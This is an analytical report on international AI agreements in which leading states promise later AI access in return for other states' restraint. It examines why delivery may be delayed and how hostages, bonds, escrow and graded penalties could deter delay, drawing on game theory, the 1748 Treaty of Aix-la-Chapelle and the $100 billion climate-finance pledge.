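# Hostages, bonds and penalties for late delivery of promised access to AI

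## Why leading states can gain by delaying promised access

Some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence ask most states to accept limits now in return for access to advanced AI later. The limit might be a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. In return, these states might get use of the best models, computing power, technical help or money. Few states can offer this. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of January 2025, the companies building the most advanced general-purpose models were mainly in the United States and China. In this report, states like these are the leading states, and those that accept limits and wait are the excluded states. Promised access is whatever the leading states have committed to deliver by a date.

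Excluded states have to keep their side of the agreement first, and a state that has kept out of AI development for three years cannot get those years back. Leading states provide the promised access only at the end, when they will probably be stronger relative to everyone else than when they signed. This is the reason for making them put something at risk in advance, which they lose if they are late. Little of the writing on AI agreements deals with this, so most of the reasoning has to come from economic theory and from treaties on other subjects.

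### How a sincere promise stops paying

Suppose a leading state values the excluded states' restraint at 100 and expects to lose 30 in lead, sales and influence by delivering access. When it signs, the bargain is worth 70 to it, compared with 0 for no bargain, so it can promise access sincerely. Some years later, once the excluded states have shown restraint, the leading state keeps the 100 whether or not it delivers, and it only has to decide whether to give up the 30. Economists call it time inconsistency when the plan that was best for an actor at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though the actor's aims are the same and it has learned nothing new.

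Excluded states can make the same calculation. If they expect the promise to lapse, they will refuse the limits, and the leading state will lose its 70. A leading state that wants the agreement therefore has a selfish reason to want to be bound by its promise.

The example is too simple in one respect, which is that restraint normally continues after the delivery date and excluded states can stop it. That makes a flat refusal expensive. Delay is much cheaper. Say that one quarter's delay saves the leading state 8 and carries a 5 percent chance that the excluded states walk out, which would cost it a further 100. The expected loss is 5, so waiting gains 3, and three months later the leading state faces the same choice again. The chance of a walkout may rise as patience runs out. It may also fall, since states that have sat out several years of development have less to go back to. (The figures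 are invented, and the application to AI is an inference from theory.)

Reputation gives a leading state a reason to deliver on time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such agreements might end if no signatory can switch off another's AI development, and argues that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. But reputation matters most to a state that expects to keep trading with the states it has let down, and Finke considers it uncertain whether states with advanced AI will still gain much from trade with states that lack it. If they do not, the main restraint on a leading state would be weakest around the time its promise falls due.

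A vague due date makes delay easier still. The limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The draft leaves the exact conditions open but suggests a research field with years of success at alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), settled expert agreement that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. Each of these calls for judgment, and many of the people best placed to judge are likely to work in the leading states. Finke found no model in the main arms control and environmental treaties, none of which sets criteria for ending the treaty altogether. He also warns that an actor might spend resources on keeping limits in place after safe development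 has become possible.

He also sees the opposite danger, that companies with money at stake will push to relax the limits early, whatever the risk. So a leading state will not always lean towards delay, because its companies may want to sell abroad sooner than its security officials would like.

### What a leading state gains by waiting

The clearest gain from delay is military, because some AI capabilities are worth most to whoever has them first. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test. US agencies have been testing it for digital espionage as well as defense. A state that has such a model six months before its neighbors can repair its own systems while theirs are still vulnerable. This gives the state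 both a prudent and a self-interested reason to delay access, and an outsider cannot tell which one led to the decision.

Delay also preserves bargaining power. A leading state can ask for something in return for access it has not yet given, such as a vote, a trade concession or help with export controls. It loses that power once it hands over something it cannot take back, such as a copy of the model. With access over the internet, it keeps that power even after delivery, because the supplier can cut off access at any time. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the risks of sharing AI's benefits, and point out that a state with geopolitical aims might count it as an advantage.

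Commercial motives are more mixed. Clare, Manning and Dennis, who summarized the same report in a post of the same title, note that wider access to US technology could win market share from China. That is a reason to deliver quickly, but only for access that turns recipients into customers. Computing power, training methods and skilled staff would help recipients build their own systems and perhaps buy less, so a leading state would probably delay these while providing subscriptions promptly.

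Delay reduces the value of the access that excluded states eventually get. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China. If that is right, an American model delivered seven months late would be roughly as good as one the excluded state could by then get from a Chinese supplier willing to share it. The leading state would have kept its promise, though late, while giving the excluded state almost nothing that it needed the agreement to get.

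### Access given and withdrawn in 2026

Three episodes from 2026 show how quickly access can change. The first began on June 12, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, when the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the company from distributing Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 to any foreign national (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no practical way to sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. By several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models instead of chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Before the order, Anthropic had let selected organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems.

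The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France the following week. On the sidelines, several delegations held talks, mainly with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, about a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, but the meeting produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation, but the G7 has no formal powers to enforce it (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*).

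Access was restored through a separate arrangement between the US government and Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reported terms gave foreign users no right to keep the access they had regained.

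European governments were still pressing for access to Mythos before the NATO summit in Ankara on July 7 and 8. EU institutions had openly demanded it, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to run evaluations. Two days before the summit, Stanciuc wrote that choosing which allies get the best AI gave President Trump unusual leverage, and expected the subject to stay almost entirely off the official agenda.

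Britain's position was less secure than it looked. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests leading models before their release. On September 9, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), and a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The US official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute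 tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement of the model, Mythos 5.1. The company said, without giving a date, that it was working with the government to widen access "as quickly as possible".

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That was 17 days after the first report of the request.

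No one broke a treaty. British testing depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation, the June shutdown lasted 18 days, and the security concerns may have been genuine. The episodes are good evidence that a leading state can withdraw access at will, but they tell us little about its motives. Still, Britain had to wait for a decision in Washington even though it is a close ally with a well-funded testing body, so a state with less to offer would probably wait longer.

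### What benefit-sharing proposals offer

Researchers mostly discuss promised access as "benefit sharing". Dennis and colleagues define this as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They distinguish three things to share: resources for developing AI (such as computing power and data), access to finished systems, and money from company profits or tax revenue. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistributing gains and transferring technology with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

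Neither the summary by Clare and colleagues nor the abstract of Adan and colleagues' paper mentions collateral, meaning something of value that the giver would lose by failing to deliver. The summary does include an "AI Growth Bond", but this is an investment scheme that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, with no penalty for late delivery. Informal writing on the subject has suggested escrow, but only speculatively and without worked-out terms. Finke refers to designs in which signatories hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. This is close to collateral, but it is meant to enforce the limits and would not directly help a state still waiting for its access.

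The conditions in these proposals tend to bind the recipients. Dennis and colleagues suggest that leading states could tie benefits to compliance with safety rules, so an excluded state that broke the rules would lose its access. A leading state that delivered late would face no matching loss.

Late delivery matters more for systems that leading states hold back on security grounds, because the market does not supply them. For other systems, excluded states lose little from a late government promise if markets deliver most of the benefit. Clare and colleagues take this possibility seriously, since users in over 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times and prices for advanced models are falling fast. The record of earlier sharing arrangements is also discouraging. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe that poorer countries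 have given researchers access to their genetic resources and have usually failed to get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products, in exchange.

### The hostages of 1748

Diplomats faced the same problem with the *Treaty of Aix la Chapelle*, which ended the War of the Austrian Succession in October 1748. France had to return its conquests in the Low Countries within six weeks of the exchange of ratifications. Britain had to return Cape Breton, an island off the Atlantic coast of Canada. The preliminary terms had required all such transfers to happen at the same time, but America was too far away for that, and the negotiators found that they could not set a date for Cape Breton's return. France would have to return its conquests first and trust Britain to follow.

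As soon as the parties had exchanged ratifications, Article IX required Britain to send the French king "two persons of rank and consideration" as hostages. They would stay until reliable word came that Britain had given back Cape Breton and its other conquests in the East and West Indies. Economists use the word "hostage" more broadly for anything its owner values and places in another's power, to be lost or harmed if the owner breaks a promise. A factory or a bank deposit can also serve as one.

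The article worked well even though the delivery date was unknown. Every month that Britain took over the transfer was another month of detention for the two men, so the penalty for delay grew without anyone having to prove that Britain was late. Britain also had to hand over copies of its orders to the officials in charge of the transfer, which let France check that the process had begun. And Britain had to return the island with the artillery and stores that, according to the inventories, were there on the day it surrendered. Without that clause, Britain could have engaged in token compliance, which satisfies the wording of a promise but withholds most of its value, by returning a stripped fortress and claiming to have kept its word.

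The article also set no date after which Britain would be in default, and it did not specify what would happen to the hostages if the island was never returned. It named no neutral party to decide whether the news from America was good enough, and France, which held the hostages, had the strongest interest in finding fault.

Money can also secure a promise, with fewer of these gaps. If Britain had pledged a sum that it would lose, wholly or partly, by failing to return the island, the sum would have been a bond. If a Dutch banker had held the money, with instructions to pay it out only on agreed conditions, the arrangement would have been an escrow. The event that obliges the banker to pay France is the trigger, and Britain's loss of the money is forfeiture. A penalty is any loss that the agreement attaches to a breach. If the parties fix a sum for the breach in the contract, such as so many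 pounds for each month of delay, lawyers call it liquidated damages. The treaty came close to this for one of the smaller parties. Under Article XIII, the Duke of Modena was to receive the cash value of any property that his former enemies could no longer return. But the commissioners were to work out that value afterwards, so nobody knew the amount in advance.

An AI model loses value over a year's wait, whereas an island like the one France was waiting for is worth about as much afterwards as before. If the security were held only until delivery, as the two hostages were, a late delivery would leave an excluded state with an old model and no compensation for the months it had lost.

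## How a hostage or a bond changes the decision to deliver

A pledge works by making a state worse off if it breaks its promise than if it keeps it. In the earlier example, a leading state that had already benefited from the excluded states' restraint ended up with 70 if it delivered access and 100 if it refused. Suppose that when it signed, it also handed over something it valued at 40, to be returned only if it delivered. Refusing would now leave it with 60, so it delivers. The excluded states can work this out in advance, so they accept the limits. The leading state ends up with 70 and gets its pledge back.

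In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) gives the general form of this reasoning with a model called the trust game. One player decides whether to trust the other, who then decides whether to honor the trust or abuse it. The second player gets P if there is no trust, R for honoring trust and T for abusing it, where T > R > P. Because T is larger than R, the second player would abuse trust. The first player foresees this and withholds trust, which leaves both worse off than if trust had been given and honored.

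Suppose the second player first posts a hostage worth K to itself, which it loses only if it abuses trust. Abuse then yields T − K, so the second player keeps its word whenever K is greater than T − R. In the AI example, T is 100 and R is 70, so any K above 30 is enough. The hostage has to be worth more than the second player would gain by breaking its promise, but it does not have to match the value of the whole bargain or the harm that a breach would do.

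Raub takes an extreme case from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go straight to the police. The prisoner would promise silence, but the kidnapper would not believe it. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to something shameful enough for blackmail or, if there is nothing to confess, to do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. Schelling was mostly interested in commitments that help one side win, such as an army burning the bridges behind it so that it cannot retreat. Raub applies the same idea to bargains that benefit both sides. *The Giving of Hostages*, an essay on the history of the word, likewise treats hostages as something one side gives to build confidence, and describes how the nuclear superpowers might have used them.

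### Why the side that pays first needs security

The economist Oliver Williamson published the commercial version of the argument in 1983 and set it out again in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). He imagined a manufacturer deciding how to fill an order. General-purpose equipment is safe because the manufacturer can sell it or use it for other work if the customer cancels. Specialized tools would make the product more cheaply but are useless for anything else, and the manufacturer must buy them before it knows whether the customer will take delivery.

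An invented example shows the effect of this exposure. Suppose the product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and neither side knows it when the order is placed. The tools cost 10 and making the product costs another 20. If the customer can cancel for free, it will cancel whenever the product is worth less to it than the price. The manufacturer then has to recover the cost of all its tools from the orders that aren't cancelled, and by Williamson's formula it breaks even at a price of about 35.5. At that price, some worthwhile trades are lost. For example, a customer for whom the product is worth 25 cancels, even though making it would cost only 20.

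Now the customer pledges 10, which the manufacturer keeps if the customer cancels. The manufacturer can lower its price to 30, because it no longer risks losing what it spent on tools. The customer takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than 20, since canceling would cost it the pledge. The customer's average profit on an order rises from 20.8 to 22. A customer that refuses to post a pledge therefore pays a higher price.

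Excluded states are in the manufacturer's position. Years of restraint are a specialized investment, because a state cannot resell them or use them for anything else if access never comes. In *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) expected firms without security to choose general-purpose investments or make no deal at all. He was writing about firms, so extending his reasoning to AI is an inference, but it suggests that excluded states without security would demand more access in return for the same limits. They might also offer only limits they could easily reverse, which would be similar to general-purpose investments. Williamson set the courts aside in his model because he thought they handled complicated disputes badly. That assumption fits states even better, since usually no court could compel a leading state to deliver.

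Murrell and Paun studied transactions between Romanian firms and the detail of their contracts. They inferred that a seller stands to lose more from a buyer's opportunism when the seller has invested specially for the relationship, and less when the buyer has also made such an investment. The buyer's investment serves as a hostage because it loses value if the relationship ends. Simple regressions don't show this pattern. It appears only with statistical methods that correct for firms choosing their investments and contracts together, so the study is moderate evidence that a buyer's investment protects the seller.

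### Deterring, compensating and signaling

A hostage can deter a breach, compensate the victim of one, or signal that the giver is likely to keep its word. Raub illustrates the difference with an employer who pays to train a new employee and worries that the employee will leave. A contract that requires the employee to repay some of the training cost if they leave early both deters leaving and compensates the employer. If the employee buys a house near the office instead, leaving becomes expensive, but the employer gets nothing if the employee leaves. The house is a better signal, though, because settling down is a bigger sacrifice for someone who expects an offer from a distant employer. It weakens their position in negotiating that offer.

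In Raub's model, a pledge separates reliable parties from unreliable ones only if posting it is a greater burden for the unreliable ones. A cash deposit may fail this test because it ties up the same money whatever the depositor intends. A leading state could send a clearer signal by pledging the cash and also letting inspectors see its companies' release schedules. This would be a small burden for a state that planned to deliver on time and a much larger one for a state that planned to stall.

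Compensation matters most when a promise can fail without bad faith. If an earthquake stops a chip factory, the excluded states lose as much as if the leading state had stalled on purpose. Raub finds that when such accidents are likely, the side that has to trust will want some compensation before it agrees. When they are rare, deterrence or a signal is enough. Laboratory evidence, including Raub and Keren's *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (1993), suggests that compensation strongly affects trust.

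Accidents also limit how large the pledge can be. If the leading state were certain that it would lose its pledge only by breaking its word, it could stake almost anything, because it could get the pledge back by delivering. But if it has a 10 percent chance of losing the pledge through bad luck, a pledge of 800 carries an expected loss of 80. That is more than the 70 the bargain is worth to the leading state, so it would prefer no agreement.

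### Why the holder may want to keep the pledge

David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, imagines a merchant who orders rice for delivery in a month. The seller fears that the merchant will refuse the rice, and asks for a deposit. But the deposit gives the seller a reason to break the contract, keep the money and sell the rice to someone else. Friedman's alternative is for the merchant to leave his eldest son with the seller as a hostage, because the merchant badly wants his son back and the seller has no use for him.

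Williamson made the same point with the example of an "ugly princess". He wrote that a king who loves two daughters equally and has to give one as a hostage should give the ugly one, because the holder will be less tempted to keep her. Parisi (2017) uses this idea to distinguish a hostage from collateral. A hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder, while collateral is generally worth about the same to both.

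Williamson gave the king this advice only for hostages used to screen good partners from bad. When a pledge has to cover the victim's losses, he wanted the holder to value it fully. If the customer's pledge of 10 had been worth only 5 to the manufacturer, the price would have had to rise again. Cash was ideal by the arithmetic of his model, but he had reservations about it because of what a holder might do to get it.

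A holder can cause the other side to breach without openly breaking any rule. Williamson's examples are withholding information the other side needs and doing the bare minimum when the job requires real cooperation. An excluded state might be slow to approve the site for promised computing hardware, or to certify the security measures the agreement requires, and then declare the delivery late. A leading state that expected this would offer less access or post a smaller pledge.

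A pledge that is useless to its holder has its own weaknesses. In the English civil war of the twelfth century, John Marshal held Newbury Castle against King Stephen. He promised to surrender if no relieving army came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. Then he used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen spared William. Friedman, who tells the story, thinks Stephen had overestimated what the boy was worth to his father, and Parisi notes that this can be hard to judge when a hostage has no market price. Stephen also had nothing to gain by killing William, because the boy was no use to him.

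Using money instead of a hostage avoids much of this trouble if a third party holds it. The leading state cannot credibly claim that a billion dollars is worth nothing, and a bank with clear instructions does not need courage to carry them out. If forfeited money goes to neither side, the excluded states have no financial reason to contrive a breach, but they also get no compensation.

Williamson's own remedy was for both sides to put specialized assets at risk. Two oil companies might supply each other in different regions, each building extra capacity for the other's orders. If the arrangement ends, both lose because that capacity sits idle, but each keeps its own plant, so neither can seize anything from the other. Excluded states already take a risk by showing restraint. A leading state could take a matching risk by building something that would be worth little unless it provided the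 promised access.

### Who can afford to wait

A leading state that is late will probably propose new terms rather than refuse outright, and say that access can begin once everyone accepts them. The result then depends on which side finds waiting harder.

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analyzed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. In one version, each player pays a fixed cost for every round of disagreement. If the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower than the other player's, the first proposer gets the whole pie. If it is even slightly higher, the first proposer gets only a share equal to the other player's cost for one round.

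In another version the pie loses value for each player as time passes. Let d₁ be the fraction of its value that remains for the first proposer after one round's wait, and d₂ the same fraction for the other player. The first proposer offers just enough to make the other player indifferent between accepting now and making a counteroffer a round later, and keeps a share of

(1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

If a leading state proposes first and keeps 98 percent of the value each round while the excluded states keep 90 percent, it gets about 85 percent of the total. If both keep 90 percent, it gets 53 percent. If the leading state is less patient, keeping 90 percent while the excluded states keep 98 percent, it gets 17 percent.

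Without a hostage or bond, a leading state that is late in delivering access usually has less reason to hurry than the excluded states. They fall further behind every month, while the leading state loses little or even gains. A penalty that grows with the delay, like the detention of the British hostages in 1748, gives the leading state more reason to deliver soon. A bond forfeited all at once on the due date would do less to shorten a delay, because the leading state would lose no more of it by waiting longer.

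Players in Rubinstein's model settle immediately because both can work out how the bargaining would end, but real negotiators often take longer. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let players' earnings during a disagreement depend on how they act, and found that even fully informed, rational players might delay. The length of the delay depended on what they could earn while they disagreed, not on how patient they were. A leading state that profits from its lead during the talks is in a similar position. Concern for fairness can also prolong bargaining. The results of *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* fitted a model in which players were inclined to refuse unequal offers, so excluded states might hold out longer than their losses from waiting would justify.

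*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models bargaining and enforcement together. Two states must first agree on one of two deals. Each prefers a different deal and holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Once they have a deal, each can gain for a while by cheating, but if either is caught, cooperation ends for good. States that care a lot about the future are less likely to cheat, because they have more to lose if cooperation ends. But they also hold out longer at the start, because they expect to live with the chosen deal for a long time.

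Fearon derives the average length of the standoff when the states do not settle at once:

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x and y are one state's shares under its better and worse deals, c₁ and c₂ are the two states' costs of going without an agreement, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. The standoff lasts 20 months on average if the deals split the benefits 60–40 and 40–60, both costs are 0.2, and r is 10 percent a year. If r is 5 percent instead, the average is 40 months.

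A strong bond could similarly give both sides more reason to bargain hard over the delivery date, the size of the penalty and the definition of access, if they expect it to hold the leading state to its promise for years. The excluded states therefore have reason to settle these terms before they accept any limits, while they can still easily refuse. Fearon also describes the opposite case, in which states expect nobody to enforce an agreement and so may as well concede good terms that they do not intend to keep. A leading state that accepts a large penalty without argument may expect never to have to pay it.

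### One quarter's delay in numbers

Suppose a leading state gains $1 billion by delivering one quarter late, and the excluded states lose $1.5 billion. The delay costs the two sides a combined $0.5 billion, so an agreement should try to prevent it. The leading state has posted a bond and will forfeit F if the body that judges delivery rules that it delivered late. That body makes mistakes and penalizes only half of real delays.

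The leading state gains g by delaying, and a real delay brings a penalty F with probability p. Its average loss is pF, so delay is no longer worthwhile when pF > g. If g is $1 billion and p is 0.5, F must be more than $2 billion. The penalty has to be more than twice the gain because the leading state escapes it half the time.

Now suppose the same body also penalizes 10 percent of deliveries that were on time. Call this probability q. Delivering on time now costs the leading state qF on average, and delivering late brings it g − pF. It prefers to be on time only if

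(p − q)F > g.

With q at 0.1, F must be more than $2.5 billion. Deterrence depends on how much more likely the leading state is to pay when it is late than when it is on time. The table keeps the gain from delay at $1 billion and varies the two probabilities.

| Chance of penalty after real delay (p) | Chance of penalty after on-time delivery (q) | Penalty must exceed | Average loss of a punctual leading state at that penalty |
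|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | $2.00bn | $0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50bn | $0.25bn |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | $3.33bn | $0.67bn |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | $5.00bn | $1.50bn |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | $1.43bn | $0.14bn |

False findings weaken deterrence, so the penalty has to be larger, and the larger penalty then falls on leading states that delivered on time. At q = 0.3, a leading state that delivers on time expects to lose $1.5 billion, which is more than it could have gained by being late, so it would have good reason not to post the bond. Raising the penalty cannot solve this, and if q is as high as p, no penalty deters delay. Better detection helps much more. With p at 0.8, a penalty of about $1.4 billion is enough to deter delay.

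Who receives the penalty also matters. In the example, the penalty is $2.5 billion, and the excluded states lose $1.5 billion from the delay. If they receive the whole penalty, a penalized delay leaves them $1 billion better off than punctual delivery, and a false finding of delay leaves them $2.5 billion better off. They would have an incentive to make deliveries late or make them look late. The agreement could instead pay them $1.5 billion and send the rest to a fund that neither side controls. They would then gain nothing from a real delay, but they would still gain from a false finding, so someone other than the excluded states has to judge whether delivery was late. They would also be undercompensated on average, because half of real delays bring no penalty.

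All these sums depend on g, which the excluded states can only estimate. Friedman tells the Norse story of the wolf Fenrir, who let the gods bind him on condition that the god Tyr put a hand in his mouth as a pledge that they would free him. Fenrir had underestimated how much the gods wanted him tied up. They left him bound, and Tyr lost the hand. If a quarter's lead in AI is really worth $10 billion to a leading state, it will pay a $2.5 billion penalty and wait, and it will probably wait another quarter if there is no further penalty.

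The probabilities depend largely on how the parties word the promise. If the agreement does not say exactly what the leading state owes and by when, the judges will excuse more real delays and condemn more punctual deliveries, which will bring p and q closer together.

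## Writing the promise so that lateness can be proved: the $100 billion climate pledge

At a UN conference in Copenhagen in December 2009, the developed countries promised the developing ones a large sum of climate money, due in 2020, in return for every country limiting its emissions. That exchange makes the pledge one of the closest precedents for promised access to AI. All sides eventually accepted that the developed countries had missed the deadline, but they still could not agree how late the money was, and no single country was answerable for the delay.

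### What the Copenhagen Accord promised

The pledge is one sentence in the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009) of the UNFCCC, the UN's framework treaty on climate change. In it, developed countries "commit to a goal of mobilizing jointly" $100 billion a year by 2020 for the needs of developing countries. According to the next sentence, the money will come from public and private sources, including "alternative sources of finance".

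The wording gave a late donor several defenses. It could say that it had sincerely pursued the "goal" and missed it. Mobilizing money is also easier than paying it, since a government that guarantees a bank's loan to a solar farm has mobilized the bank's money. "Jointly" meant that no country owed any particular amount. The sentence also opens with the condition that the commitment holds in the context of "meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation", so a donor could reply that the recipients had not cut their emissions enough.

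The negotiators were more exact about emissions targets than about money. The Accord has an appendix with a blank table in which each developed country was to enter its emissions target by the end of January 2010, but it has no such table for the money. It promised "rigorous, robust and transparent" accounting but left the method to existing and future guidelines, and it set up a panel to study where the money might come from. It attached no penalty to a shortfall, although the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had an enforcement system for emissions targets.

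Later conferences filled some of the gaps in the pledge, mostly in the donors' favor. According to the UNFCCC Standing Committee on Finance's *Second report on progress towards achieving the goal* (2024), reporting guidelines adopted in 2011 recognized that private finance counted toward the goal, and the 2015 conference extended the goal to 2025.

### Two years late, three years late or never

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has counted the money since 2015 at the donors' request. Its totals, in billions of dollars, are these:

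| Year | Total | Public money | Private money mobilized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 | 68.4 | 13.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 73.1 | 14.4 |
| 2022 | 115.9 | 91.6 | 21.9 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | 104.3 | 22.9 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | 101.6 | 30.5 |

Export credits make up the rest. The first three rows come from the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2022* (2024). For 2024, the private figure comes from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) and the public figure from Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026). The 2023 split is derived from the yearly changes given in these two articles.

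By the OECD's count, the developed countries were two years late. They would have been three years late if only public money had counted, and on time if the pledge had allowed them to average the five years, because the average is about $112 billion.

The charity Oxfam reached much lower figures. It put the 2022 total at $28–35 billion, and its *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) estimates $31–42.5 billion for 2023 and $32.5–44.5 billion for 2024. The totals differ because Oxfam measures what the donors gave up, not because it disputes the OECD's arithmetic. It leaves out private finance and counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift, whereas the OECD counts loans at face value. Loans made up 69 percent of the public money in 2022.

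Suppose a donor lends $100 million for ten years at 2 percent interest when it could have earned 5 percent elsewhere. The repayments are worth about $77 million today, so the loan includes a gift of about $23 million. Oxfam counts only the gift, and if climate is a secondary aim of the project, its low estimate counts only 30 percent of that, or about $7 million. A donor that reported the loan at face value would claim $100 million. Kowalzig and colleagues attribute most of the gap between donors' totals and Oxfam's to loans, and a smaller part to generous labeling of projects as climate-related.

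A related complaint is that donors relabel aid they would have given anyway. In *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* (2026), the campaign group 350.org warned that governments were repackaging money from shrinking aid budgets. The Accord called for "new and additional" funding, but without a baseline nobody can show which money is new.

Oxfam campaigns for more climate finance, and its figures are further from the pledge's wording than the OECD's, because the pledge never promised a given level of sacrifice. But Oxfam's figures are probably closer to what many recipients thought they had been promised. The UNFCCC Standing Committee on Finance did not settle the dispute, because countries had never agreed on an accounting method, or even on whether to count money when they committed it or when they paid it out. Countries' own preliminary reports for 2022 totalled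 $67.1 billion, with narrower coverage than the OECD's figures.

If the Accord had included a penalty of $5 billion for each year the donors fell short, the amount they owed by the end of 2024 would have depended on the method of counting: $10 billion on the OECD's count, $15 billion if only public money counted, $25 billion on Oxfam's count and nothing on the five-year average. Both sides would have had a respectable argument about how much was due.

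### What the delay did to later talks

In 2024 the parties agreed on a successor to the pledge. The decision, quoted in Climate Funds Update (2026), sets a goal of "at least USD 300 billion per year by 2035", with developed countries "taking the lead". It also calls on "all actors" to help raise the total from all sources to $1.3 trillion a year.

The new goal is larger and, in some ways, vaguer. Kowalzig and colleagues point out that the decision does not say how much of the $300 billion developed countries must provide, or whether voluntary payments between developing countries count. The new goal will also count all lending by the multilateral development banks, which many countries own together, while the old goal counted only the share attributable to developed countries. That share was $50.5 billion of the banks' $71.3 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Climate Finance Provided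 and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024*. On those figures, the rule change alone would add $20.8 billion to the amount counted.

It is not yet clear where the money for the new goal will come from. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) found that governments' multi-year pledges of public finance had fallen from about $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Only five countries had made new pledges, and the United States had withdrawn from international climate efforts. Pledges are an imperfect guide to payments, since some donors have missed theirs and others have exceeded them.

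At COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, many developing countries criticized the lack of progress on finance, as Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported. Their negotiating bloc, the G77 and China, wanted to discuss how developed countries should divide the burden among themselves, according to Raman (2026), in *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*. Developed countries talked instead about "new contributors". Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, adds that they pushed for a paragraph requiring the next two years of finance talks to be "non-punitive and non-prescriptive". (Both articles come from the Third World Network, an advocacy group that sides with the developing countries.)

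It is hard to say how much of this distrust the late $100 billion caused, because aid cuts and the American withdrawal would have soured the talks anyway. But 17 years after Copenhagen, the parties were still arguing about who owes what, and the recipients had to fight to keep the subject on the agenda. According to Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice has given developing countries some legal support. But a general duty to provide finance does not settle how much any one country owes.

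### One debt or several

The OECD's list of developed countries consists of 38 states and the European Union. If one of them paid nothing in 2020, the total was lower by the amount it would have contributed, but nobody could say that it had broken its promise.

A joint promise also weakens any penalty. In the last section's example, it took more than $2.5 billion to deter one leading state from a delay worth $1 billion. Now let *n* leading states make one joint promise and split any penalty equally. Each bears only F/n, so in the same notation the condition becomes

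F > n × g / (p − q).

Two states need a joint penalty of more than $5 billion, and four need more than $10 billion. Even then, the penalty deters lateness only if each state expects the others to be on time. If a state is sure that another will be late, it expects the joint penalty whatever it does, so being late as well costs it nothing more. With separate debts, each state's penalty depends only on its own conduct.

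Under joint and several liability, a stronger form of collective debt, the creditor can demand the whole sum from any one debtor. This would protect excluded states if a leading state withdrew, and it would give the leading states a reason to watch one another. It might work for money, if any state would agree to it, but it makes little sense for access to a particular model, because China cannot switch on a model that runs in American data centers. The simplest solution is for each leading state to owe its own share of access, and for any joint guarantee to cover only money.

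### How AI access differs from climate money

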